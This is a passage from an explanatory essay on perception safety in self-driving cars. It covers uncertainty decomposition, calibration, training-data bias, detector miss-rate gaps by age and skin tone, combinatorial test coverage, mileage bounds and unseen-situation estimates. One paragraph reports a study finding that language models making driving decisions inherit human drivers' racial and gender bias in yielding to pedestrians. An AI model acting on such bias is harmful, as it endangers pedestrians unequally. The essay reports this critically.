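Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) provide the experimental evidence against the formula in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They tested 12 methods that allow the entropy split, including ensembles, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the two parts ranked the images similarly, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If the parts captured different things, an image could easily rank high on one and low on the other.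 Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers put this at no more than 0.45 in a related test.

The same benchmark partly supports the division. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired an estimator designed to detect unfamiliar images with an ordinary network's scores, the correlation fell to 0.15. Measures built for each purpose may therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty, even if splitting one entropy does not. The experiments used photographs of single subjects, not street scenes.

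Other researchers defend the division more directly. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites a paper by Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier whose title calls it "Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning". *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds experimental support by testing a model designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The model's epistemic measure correlated with its errors. Its aleatoric measure was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions, and correlated with disagreement among human labellers where the data recorded it.

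One could answer Young that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. He replies that this abandons the definition as people state it, and that engineers who use the definition in practice nearly always mean more of the same kind. The ICLR Blogposts article *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* takes a middle position and would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels, provided that people who use them also define exactly what they mean. Exact definitions are needed because existing ones conflict even in simple cases. If a model has narrowed the possibilities to two networks that give opposite answers, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by disagreement, but close to zero when measured by the number of candidates left.

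That compromise seems right for driving. The words are useful as long as an engineer also says which data or sensor would reduce the uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a kind these words do not cover, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the chosen variables and categories are adequate. For example, all four members of an ensemble may give "pedestrian" a high score for someone riding one of the electric scooters mentioned earlier because no other label fits better, and those scores would not show that a category is missing.

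### Calibration

Whatever the source of the uncertainty, engineers can ask whether the scores match the results. A network is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(output is right | score = s) = s

Of the detections with a score of 0.9, 90% should be right. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, name expected calibration error (ECE) as a widely used measure of how far a network departs from this. Engineers sort N test outputs into B bands by score. For each band b, they take the number of outputs n_b, the average score s_b and the share that is right, a_b. Then

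ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − s₁| + … + (n_B/N) × |a_B − s_B|

The figures below are for an invented test with 1,000 detections.

| Score band | Detections | Average score | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.055, so the scores are off by 5.5 percentage points on average, and here they are too high in every band. A low ECE does not make a network useful. If a network gives every detection a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help distinguish good detections from bad ones.

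Calibration is also an average over the data the engineers used. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.90 to 1,000 test detections and 900 are right, which is perfect calibration at that score. Suppose also that 950 of the detections come from dry daytime streets, where 870 are right, or about 92%, and the other 50 come from rainy nights, where only 30 are right, or 60%. Both conditions are inside an ODD like Waymo's, but the score slightly understates the network's reliability on dry days and greatly overstates it on rainy nights.

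In general, for parts g of the domain,

P(right | s) = sum over g of P(g | s) × P(right | s, g)

The left side can equal s even if some terms on the right are far from it. The rarer a part is, the less the others need to differ from s to offset it. If rainy nights supplied only 10 of the 1,000 detections, with the same 60% accuracy, an accuracy of 90.3% everywhere else would be enough to keep the overall accuracy at about 90%.

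The average changes with the car's surroundings. If 40% of these detections come from rainy nights during a wet winter, the network's detections with scores of 0.90 are right only about 79% of the time, even though the car is still within its domain and the software has not changed.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw numbers by one constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give "pedestrian" a score of 0.74 instead of 0.94. The order of the labels stays the same. A single T can correct scores that are too high on average, but it cannot raise them by day and lower them on rainy nights. Engineers could fit a separate T for each condition if they knew which conditions mattered and had enough examples of each. Arnez and colleagues add that the correction holds only relative to the validation data, and that a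 model is no longer calibrated on out-of-distribution inputs.

### Reported doubt and unreported error

Suppose the car in the invented test slows down whenever a detection scores below 0.9. It would slow down for 500 of the 1,000 detections, of which 165 are wrong and 335 are right, so about two-thirds of the slowdowns would be unnecessary. These low scores are reported doubt, because the system has produced a number that other software can act on, even though the ODD gives no reason to slow down. Reported doubt can still lead to harm if nothing acts on the number, or if the response is itself dangerous, such as stopping in a fast lane.

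The other 500 detections score 0.9 or higher, and 50 of them are wrong. The car treats these unreported errors the same as the 450 correct detections. Raising the threshold would catch some of them, but the car would also slow down needlessly more often.

Better calibration would not remove these wrong detections either. It would lower the average score in the top band from 0.96 to 0.90, which correctly indicates that one detection in ten is wrong, but not which one. To identify it while driving, the car needs information that the score does not contain, such as data from another sensor.

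## Bias in the training data

Some of these confident errors come from the network's training data. An ODD lists conditions but not how often each one occurs. Waymo's ODD covers all hours of the day, for example, so a million images taken only at noon would all fall within those hours. A dataset can therefore lie entirely inside the ODD and still misrepresent the driving the cars will do. This is sampling bias, a systematic difference between how often situations appear in the data and how often they occur in operation.

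To measure the difference, the developer needs to know the frequencies in operation, which change whenever the operator opens a new district or extends its hours.

### How the data become skewed

Most public driving datasets come from a few cities in one country, usually in similar weather, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, which compares five such datasets.

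| Dataset | Recorded in or around | Night scenes? | Rain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | No | No |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | No | No |
| Argoverse | Miami and Pittsburgh | Yes | No |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco | Yes | Yes |

A set marked "yes" may still contain very few such images. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) examined pedestrians in four other sets of street images. Of the 5,917 images with labelled pedestrians, 26% showed night scenes, a share raised by one set that contained only night scenes. Annotators could judge the weather in 4,077 images, and only 277 of these, about 7%, showed rain. Fog and snow were too rare to analyse.

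The choice of streets can also distort the test. If nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and test sets, the test will overstate how well the system performs. Abrecht and colleagues mention the Cityscapes dataset, which avoids this by assigning each city to only one set.

Some road users are rare in datasets because they are rare on the street. Children made up 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled, or 2.9%. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a perfectly representative sample of 100,000 pedestrians contains only 50 wheelchair users. Class imbalance of this kind can leave a network with too few examples even without sampling bias.

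When two things always appear together in the training images, a network can learn to treat one as evidence of the other. Suppose every pedestrian in the images is on a pavement or a marked crossing. The network can then reduce its training loss by treating the stripes as evidence of a person, and someone who crosses elsewhere may get a lower score. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a monkey as a person after researchers pasted a guitar over the picture. More images of people on crossings would strengthen the link between stripes and people, so the training data should also include people away from crossings and crossings without people.

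Labels can be wrong too. Abrecht and colleagues cite a tool by Kang and colleagues that found several types of labelling error in public and private datasets. Systematic errors are especially harmful because they can affect both training and testing. Suppose a set of dark images contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators overlook 50 of them. The detector finds 874 of the 950 labelled pedestrians, so its measured miss rate is 8%. If it also misses the 50 unlabelled ones, which is likely if they are hard to see, its true miss rate is 12.6%.

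Developers can't label everything a fleet records, so they keep the scenes that seem useful. Suppose pedestrians wait at the kerb in a million clips and step into the road in 1,000 of them. The developers keep all 1,000 and a random 1% of the rest, which makes 10,990 clips. Pedestrians now step out in 9.1% of the clips instead of 0.1%, and a prediction network trained on them may make the car brake needlessly. If developers instead keep only clips in which the car braked hard, they lose the dangerous cases in which it didn't brake because it failed to detect a pedestrian.

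Simulation can supply scenes that are rare or too dangerous to stage, but simulated images differ from camera images in ways that may affect what the network learns. If developers simulate all the wheelchair users and record everyone else, the network could learn to recognise computer graphics instead of wheelchairs. Li and colleagues kept generated images out of their tests because such images can look unnatural.

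A model can also learn the wrong behaviour from accurate data. Human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias when giving way to pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose language models, including some that accept images, for the same bias in their driving decisions. As its title states, the models can inherit this bias. A larger sample of human driving would not remove it, since the sample would record the same behaviour more precisely.

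### Covariate, label and concept shift

Hodge and colleagues classify changes between training and operation by which part of the distribution of inputs x and labels y changes.

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes, but p(y | x) stays the same. Developers train a network mostly on daytime images, and the operator then runs the cars at night. The images are darker, but a person in them is still a person.
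- Label shift: p(y) changes, but p(x | y) stays the same. A delivery company opens nearby, and cyclists rise from 2% to 10% of road users. Each cyclist looks the same as before.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes, but p(x) stays the same. Developers have been labelling riders of electric scooters as pedestrians and then decide to give them their own class. The same image now has a different correct label.

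All three kinds of shift can happen inside an ODD. Hodge and colleagues list sampling bias among the causes of covariate shift and of changes in the labels, because a situation that developers under-sampled will be more common on the road than in their data. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. At night, for example, images are darker and the mix of road users is different.

Developers can correct an estimate for a change in p(x) or p(y) if they know the new frequencies. After a concept shift, however, some of the old labels are wrong, so someone has to relabel the images.

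### Correcting a test result for the wrong mix

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night. Developers test it on 10,000 pedestrians, 5% of them in night scenes. It misses 95 of the 9,500 daytime pedestrians and 40 of the 500 at night, so the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%

In operation, 40% of the pedestrians the cars meet are out at night. The rate is then

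0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 8% = 3.8%

The cars now miss almost three times the share of pedestrians that the test suggested. As with the calibration of scores on rainy nights, only the mix of conditions has changed, and the cars are still inside an ODD that includes all hours.

Developers can correct the estimate without recording anything new. They give each group g a weight equal to its share in operation divided by its share in the test:

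w(g) = P(g in operation) / P(g in test)

The weight is 0.40/0.05 = 8 for night and 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63 for day. The 95 daytime misses count as 60 and the 40 night misses as 320, for a total of 380 out of 10,000, or 3.8%.

The corrected figure is less precise than the original because it relies heavily on a small group. With 40 misses among 500 pedestrians, a standard 95% interval for the night miss rate runs from about 5.6% to 10.4%, which puts the overall rate in operation between about 2.8% and 4.8%. The method also assumes that night in the test resembles night in operation. If the night scenes in the test all come from well-lit streets, the weight of 8 is applied to a miss rate that does not represent night in operation. The method cannot calculate a weight for a condition that the test never sampled, because that condition's share of the test is zero.

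Developers can use the same weights in training, but the network still sees no new pedestrians and may simply memorise the few it has.

### Pedestrians whom detectors miss more often

Li and colleagues measured how much miss rates differ between groups by running eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images. Two people labelled age and gender independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. For skin tone, the researchers used existing labels for 3,513 people in a single dataset. They included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hiding them, and applied the usual 50% threshold for the overlap between predicted and true boxes.

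| Group | Average miss rate by day | Average miss rate at night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 21.7% | 41.9% |
| Children | 43.8% | 68.5% |
| Men | 20.2% | 36.6% |
| Women | 20.0% | 40.1% |
| Lighter skin | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Darker skin | 35.2% | 58.0% |

The age result is the most consistent. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset pairs. The gap averaged 19.7 percentage points across day and night combined.

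That overall gap is smaller than both the daytime gap of 22.1 points and the nighttime gap of 26.6 points because the adults and children appeared in different mixes of day and night images. The published rates imply that about 26% of the adults but only about 12% of the children appeared in night scenes. Darkness therefore raised the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, which narrowed the overall gap.

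The skin-tone result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it is evidence of a severe problem in two detectors but not of a general one. The average gap in miss rate over day and night was 7.5 points, but YOLOX and RetinaNet, which both find objects in a single pass over the image, produced nearly all of it. YOLOX missed 38.8% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 8.1% of lighter-skinned ones. For the other six detectors, the average gap was only about 0.2 points, and at night they missed darker-skinned pedestrians slightly less often than lighter-skinned ones. The published night percentages also correspond to small groups, with only 116 darker-skinned pedestrians and 71 children.

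Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. They found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, which contain little information. Size is therefore a plausible cause, but rarity could also explain the gap, because children are rare in the training data as well as small. A developer would need a higher-resolution camera if the cause is size, but more pictures of children if it is rarity.

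A later experiment on posture shows that rarity is not always the cause. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. They sorted the pedestrians by posture automatically, using the marked positions of their joints. At a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average.

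The detectors did not always miss rarer poses more often. People standing with straight legs close together were a minority, at 39%, and the detectors missed them 6.8 percentage points more often than other people. But people with straight arms were three times as common as people with a bent elbow, and the detectors missed them 4.9 points more often. The detectors also missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, although the two views were about equally common. These shares describe the test images, so they are only indirect evidence of what was rare in training.

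Hidden body parts made a larger difference. On average, hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A parked car typically hides the legs. Li and colleagues left out most such pedestrians, so their miss rates probably understate how often detectors miss pedestrians on a busy street.

The two studies conflict on whether a better detector is also a fairer one. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower miss rates generally had smaller gaps between postures, and the best of them, a version of Cascade R-CNN, had the smallest. In the study by Li and colleagues, another version of Cascade R-CNN missed 7.9% of adults and 30.8% of children, a wider gap than average. Both findings may be right, since the two versions were trained differently and one study compared postures while the other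 compared ages, but a low overall miss rate does not guarantee a small gap.

### Detectors that cross a border

Wang and colleagues trained detectors on each of their five datasets and tested them on the others. The detectors used lidar to find cars and draw a three-dimensional box around each one. They were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A car counted as found only if its predicted and true boxes overlapped by more than 70% by volume. The results below are for one detector, PointRCNN, on nearby and fully visible cars.

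| What the researchers did | KITTI-trained, tested on Waymo | Waymo-trained, tested on KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the detector unchanged | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Added the difference in average car size to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Retrained it on the original scenes with cars resized to match the new place | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrained it on ten labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9 | 67.0 |
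| Trained it on data from the new place from the start | 85.3 | 82.5 |

The unchanged detectors could still find foreign cars, and their errors were mainly in the size of the boxes. When the researchers lowered the required overlap to below 40%, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there. Germany's best-selling car was about four metres long and America's about five, and the detectors kept predicting sizes close to those they had learned. When the researchers replaced each predicted size with the true one, the German-trained detector's result on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

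Misjudging another vehicle's length can matter when a car has to pass a parked lorry or judge a gap. The error could also occur inside an ODD limited to a single American city if most of the training data came from Germany.

The datasets differ in lidar as well as country, so the experiment does not isolate geography. The nuScenes data, for example, have far fewer laser points per car. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on that dataset and 89.0 on Lyft's, by a measure that compares boxes seen from above. Even so, the large gain from correct box sizes makes size the best explanation for most of the loss between KITTI and Waymo.

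### What public detectors show about commercial systems

None of these experiments tested a commercial driving system. Wang and colleagues used data that Waymo had published, but not Waymo's own detector. Robotaxi companies can combine several sensors and train on their own recordings, so their miss rates could be much lower than those above.

A vehicle captures more than one frame of each person, but a detector's misses are unlikely to be independent, because the person's size, posture and lighting hardly change from one frame to the next. If a detector missed a child in 47% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same child in ten frames in a row would be about 0.05%. The true chance could be far higher, and it cannot be measured from single images.

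The public tests therefore show that detectors can be much worse for some people even when the average looks acceptable. Only the companies have the data to show how large the gaps are in a particular robotaxi. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* reports that the researchers who ran the age and skin-tone tests hoped manufacturers would be more open about how they train their detectors and how well these perform.

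### Four criteria for a dataset

Hodge and colleagues give four criteria for judging whether data are good enough for a safety-critical model. The data should be *complete*, meaning that they cover the intended ODD, and *relevant*, meaning that the training set contains nothing from outside it. They should also be *accurate*, meaning that collection and processing have not introduced unintended shifts, and *balanced*, meaning that their distribution within and between classes suits the purpose.

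The right balance depends on what the data is for. A developer might make half the training images night scenes so that the network learns them well. To estimate the overall miss rate, the developer needs a test set with 40% night scenes, as in operation, or the weights described above. Abrecht and colleagues also recommend testing each subgroup separately.

Relevance is harder to defend as a strict rule that excludes all training data from outside the ODD. Wang and colleagues retrained detectors on 20 German scenes after initial training on Lyft's or Waymo's American data, and these detectors performed as well as one trained from scratch on 500 German scenes. Discarding the American data as outside a German ODD would have meant needing about 25 times as many German scenes. It seems better to apply the rule to test data, where foreign scenes would distort the performance estimate.

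To check completeness, developers have to link their images to the conditions in the ODD. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral proposal published in 2026, sets out a procedure for this:

1. Engineers describe the ODD in ordinary language.
2. They break the description down into dimensions, such as road type and weather.
3. They turn the dimensions into a formal set of scenarios. Each combines the vehicle's motion, the other road users and the environment, and logical rules remove implausible cases, such as a car crossing a motorway.
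4. They examine which of the dimensions an existing dataset covers.
5. They delete images that the scenarios do not need and collect more where a scenario has too few.

Engineers can then look up the images for any scenario or the scenarios for any image. If D(s) is the set of images that belong to scenario s, the dataset is complete when every D(s) contains at least one image, and it has sufficient support when every D(s) contains at least k. Rabe does not say how large k should be. A third property is that the data represent the ODD without bias. Checking this requires knowing how often each condition occurs, so if an ODD only lists conditions, engineers would have to add their frequencies from traffic counts or fleet records.

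The proposal's abstract claims that the procedure allows much smaller datasets without loss of performance. But it gives no figures and lists tests on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes as future work.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding the missing data for one group can affect performance on others. In the posture experiment, for example, Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave a general-purpose detector additional training on pedestrian images. At a score threshold of 0.75, this almost halved the disadvantage of people with their legs together, from 12.6 to 6.8 points. But the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

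Tracing, like sorting recordings under an ODD's headings, can miss details that nobody specified. A dataset could satisfy Rabe's first two properties and still contain hardly anyone standing with their legs together. Abrecht and colleagues therefore recommend recording in many different real situations, so that such details get into the data by chance.

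## Limited exposure to rare situations and combinations

Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many different real situations, but this adds an unexpected detail to a dataset only if a recording car happens to encounter it. Even without sampling bias, parts of the ODD would still be missing from the data, because some situations are very rare and conditions combine in more ways than anyone can record.

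### Combinations of ordinary conditions

Imagine an ODD described by 12 attributes, such as weather, light and road type, each with four possible values. Choosing one value for every attribute gives one case, and the number of cases is

4¹² = 16,777,216

Recording each case once, at one per second, would take 194 days without a break, even if the cases turned up on request.

A test can leave out most of these cases if failures depend on only a few attributes at a time. If a detector fails whenever it is dark and raining, any dark and rainy scene will reveal the failure, whatever the other ten attributes are. Engineers therefore count smaller combinations. There are 66 ways to choose two attributes out of 12, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. That makes 1,056 pairs, of which a single scene contains 66.

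*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage, also called *t*-wise coverage, for a set of scenes S:

coverage = (valid combinations of *t* values that appear in S) / (all valid combinations of *t* values)

Valid combinations exclude those that cannot occur, such as deep snow on a hot day. Engineers also have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges, so one test at 31 km/h counts as covering the whole range from 30 to 50 km/h.

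The table applies this to the imaginary ODD, treating every combination as valid. The third column gives a lower limit on the number of scenes needed, because any *t* attributes have 4ᵗ combinations of values and one scene contains only one of them. With 12 attributes, covering all combinations of two, three or four values takes more scenes than this limit. The last column gives the average coverage when engineers draw 108 scenes at random, with all values equally likely.

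| Values combined | Number of combinations | Lower limit on scenes needed | Covered by 108 random scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,056 | 16 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 14,080 | 64 | 82% |
| 4 | 126,720 | 256 | 34% |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 0.0006% |

About a hundred scenes are almost enough to cover the pairs, and a careful selection needs fewer. But a detector might miss a pedestrian only when it is dark, it is raining and the person is holding an umbrella. The test set might contain a dark, rainy scene without an umbrella, an umbrella in daytime rain and an umbrella on a dry night. The detector passes all three, and pairwise coverage is complete, but the test set lacks the combination that fails. The 108 random scenes would have an 82% chance of including it. A set of 32 scenes, however well chosen, contains at most half of the 64 value combinations for those three attributes.

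### What covering the pairs guarantees

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) state that if *n* or fewer parameters trigger every fault in a system, testing every *n*-way combination of parameter values is effectively as good as testing everything, at least when each parameter has only a few discrete values. The evidence that *n* is small comes from ordinary software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, the institute's studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most failures, and that all or nearly all failures involved no more than six.

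A test set usually finds more faults than its coverage guarantees. In *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a set that covered all five-way combinations and detected every fault planted in a program, including some that needed nine factors to trigger them. They also give an example in which 60% of faults might need one factor, 25% two, 10% three and 5% four. Covering all pairs would then guarantee finding 85% of the faults. The 108 random scenes would find about 95% on average, because they happen to include many larger combinations.

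It is doubtful whether these figures apply to a neural network. An ordinary program often fails because one line of code mishandles a particular combination of values, and it then fails every time that combination occurs. A detector that misses 8% of pedestrians at night will pass a single night scene 92% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence that it will pass other scenes with the same values. More fundamentally, researchers consider a perception system impossible to specify fully except by its training set, which leaves any test of it incomplete (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*).

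Testing combinations still finds faults. *ComOpT* (2021) presents a tool that generates such tests for a simulator. Its developers applied it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found situations in which the simulated car hit crossing pedestrians and others in which it could not make a simple right turn. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends adding random tests, since a fault may depend on more factors than the chosen *t*.

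A coverage score can also hide missing combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging sets of simulated scenarios, scores each set with a weighted average of its coverage of individual values and its coverage of pairs of values. With equal weights, a set that covers every individual value but only 60% of the pairs scores 80%. The method includes pairs because driving failures often come from an interaction between the setting and someone's behaviour.

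*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the share of untested combinations to help estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. But developers also need to know how often those combinations occur in driving, because an untested 1% could account for one trip in a million or one trip in ten.

### Miles without a failure

Driving without a failure puts a limit on how often failures can occur. Suppose every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a failure, independently of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

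(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happens.

The best-known application to driving is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

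3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with up to 231 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death during the test would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n and the distance to 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, if the true rate equalled the human one. Injuries are common enough to measure sooner. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be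 enough to show a rate at least as low.

These benchmarks are for all American roads, but a city-only ODD needs a benchmark for city driving. If human drivers in cities caused half as many deaths per mile as drivers nationwide, the 275 million miles would become 550 million.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula above, and it hardly matters for an estimate based on 96 deaths. A better objection appears in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. One contributor points out that developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a car beforehand, so the useful question is how much the miles add to that confidence. Fewer miles may then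 be enough if the earlier evidence is sound. The contributor still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing claims of great safety based on far too little driving.

The rule bounds the death rate over all miles combined, so it covers rare situations only as part of the total. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves some unusual condition. The 275 million miles include 27,500 miles of it, and the upper bound on the death rate for those miles alone is 3/27,500, or about one death in 9,200 miles. The car could be extremely dangerous in that condition and still have an excellent overall record. If the operator later expands into a district where the condition is common, the old bound no longer applies.

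### How much driving is still unseen

The rule of three applies only to a specified event, such as a fatal crash. Developers also want to know how often the car will encounter kinds of situations that are missing from their data and that they can't list in advance. The total probability of these unseen kinds is called the missing mass. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the German Enigma cipher.

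Suppose developers draw 100,000 scenes at random from the driving they expect, sort them into kinds and find 400 kinds that occur exactly once. These figures are illustrative. If N is the number of scenes and f₁ the number of kinds seen once, the Good-Turing estimate is

P(next scene is of a new kind) ≈ f₁/N = 400/100,000 = 0.4%

In the sample of 100,000 scenes, 400 are the only ones of their kind. Each of these would have been new if it had arrived last, so 0.4% is a natural estimate of the chance that the next scene will be of a new kind. If the fleet then makes 500,000 trips and each trip contributes one random scene, about 2,000 scenes will be of kinds that the sample lacked.

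The estimate is reasonably precise when its assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/N for a sample of size N, whatever the true frequencies are. For 100,000 scenes, the typical error is 0.25 percentage points in the worst case. It is probably much smaller here, because far fewer kinds are missing than in the worst case.

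The estimate assumes that scenes are independent, but consecutive frames from one drive are not. If a car passes a horse-drawn carriage once in 100,000 frames, the carriage may appear in 50 of them and so not count as a kind seen once, which makes the estimate too low. Counting each kind at most once per drive, and using the number of drives for N, reduces the problem. The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble the sample, so a new district or a new type of vehicle invalidates it.

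The estimate also depends on how finely the developers sort the scenes. It would be 100% if every distinct array of pixels were its own kind, because all 100,000 scenes would be singletons, and zero if "street" were the only kind. Readers therefore need the list of kinds to interpret a figure of 0.4%.

One example may be too few for a network to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to kinds with fewer examples than some required minimum. Good-Turing estimation allows this because it also estimates the total probability of kinds seen exactly once, at about 2f₂/N, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If f₂ is 150, this probability is 0.3%, and about 0.7% of future scenes would be of kinds with at most one example in the data.

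The method estimates the total probability of the missing kinds but does not identify them. By the rule of three, if a kind named in advance does not appear in 100,000 scenes, its probability is at most about 0.003%. If all the missing kinds are that rare, there must be at least 134 of them to make up the 0.4%, and there could be many thousands.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Whether finding and fixing failures one by one can work depends on how many kinds of situation developers have missed. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles, so they see about 1,000 surprises.

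| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after all fixes | Almost unlimited, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second world, the developers fix about 1,000 problems and the car is hardly safer. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing, even if every fix works and causes no new fault. These surprises form a heavy tail, a set of rare events that are individually negligible but significant in total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position paper, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. Cars would also need to detect when they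 have met a surprise.

Koopman returned to the argument in 2026 in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, saying that a surprise can consist entirely of ordinary things. Any good driving dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they mean to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The two images may differ only at the foot of the pole. Rare combinations of common things account for many rare events, so heavy tails and combinations are partly the same problem.

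The two worlds show what a heavy tail would do, but they are not evidence that driving has one. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in a slide heading. His 2026 essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that a mistake made without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. Under that definition, no failure could count as evidence against the argument.

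But Good-Turing estimation can distinguish the two worlds. In the first, developers should find almost no surprises that occurred only once in the billion miles. In the second, about 990 of their 1,000 surprises should have occurred only once, and the next one would have about a 99% chance of being new. A company could group its own failures by cause and count them. If most of them repeat earlier ones, or if the overall failure rate falls steeply after each round of fixes, the tail is lighter than Koopman fears. The true distribution probably lies somewhere between the two worlds and may differ between cities.

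Koopman concludes that developers will never catch every edge case, and that the relevant question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Koopman thinks catching enough is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, the industry relies on remote workers to help with situations the cars cannot resolve themselves.

### Conditions that nobody listed

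Counting combinations and counting kinds both start from a list of things to look for. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) argue that no such list can be complete because traffic is an open world, in which almost anything can happen. They describe writing an ODD as an attempt to turn this open world into a closed one with fixed assumptions. Engineers can derive what the car must handle inside the closed world, but the assumptions may be false, so some risk always remains. A smaller ODD reduces this risk. Perhaps only a car designed to be as cautious as possible could remove it, but that car would make very little progress.

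Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, reach a similar conclusion in steps:

1. To define an ODD, engineers must separate the relevant part of the surroundings from the irrelevant part, or the description would never end.
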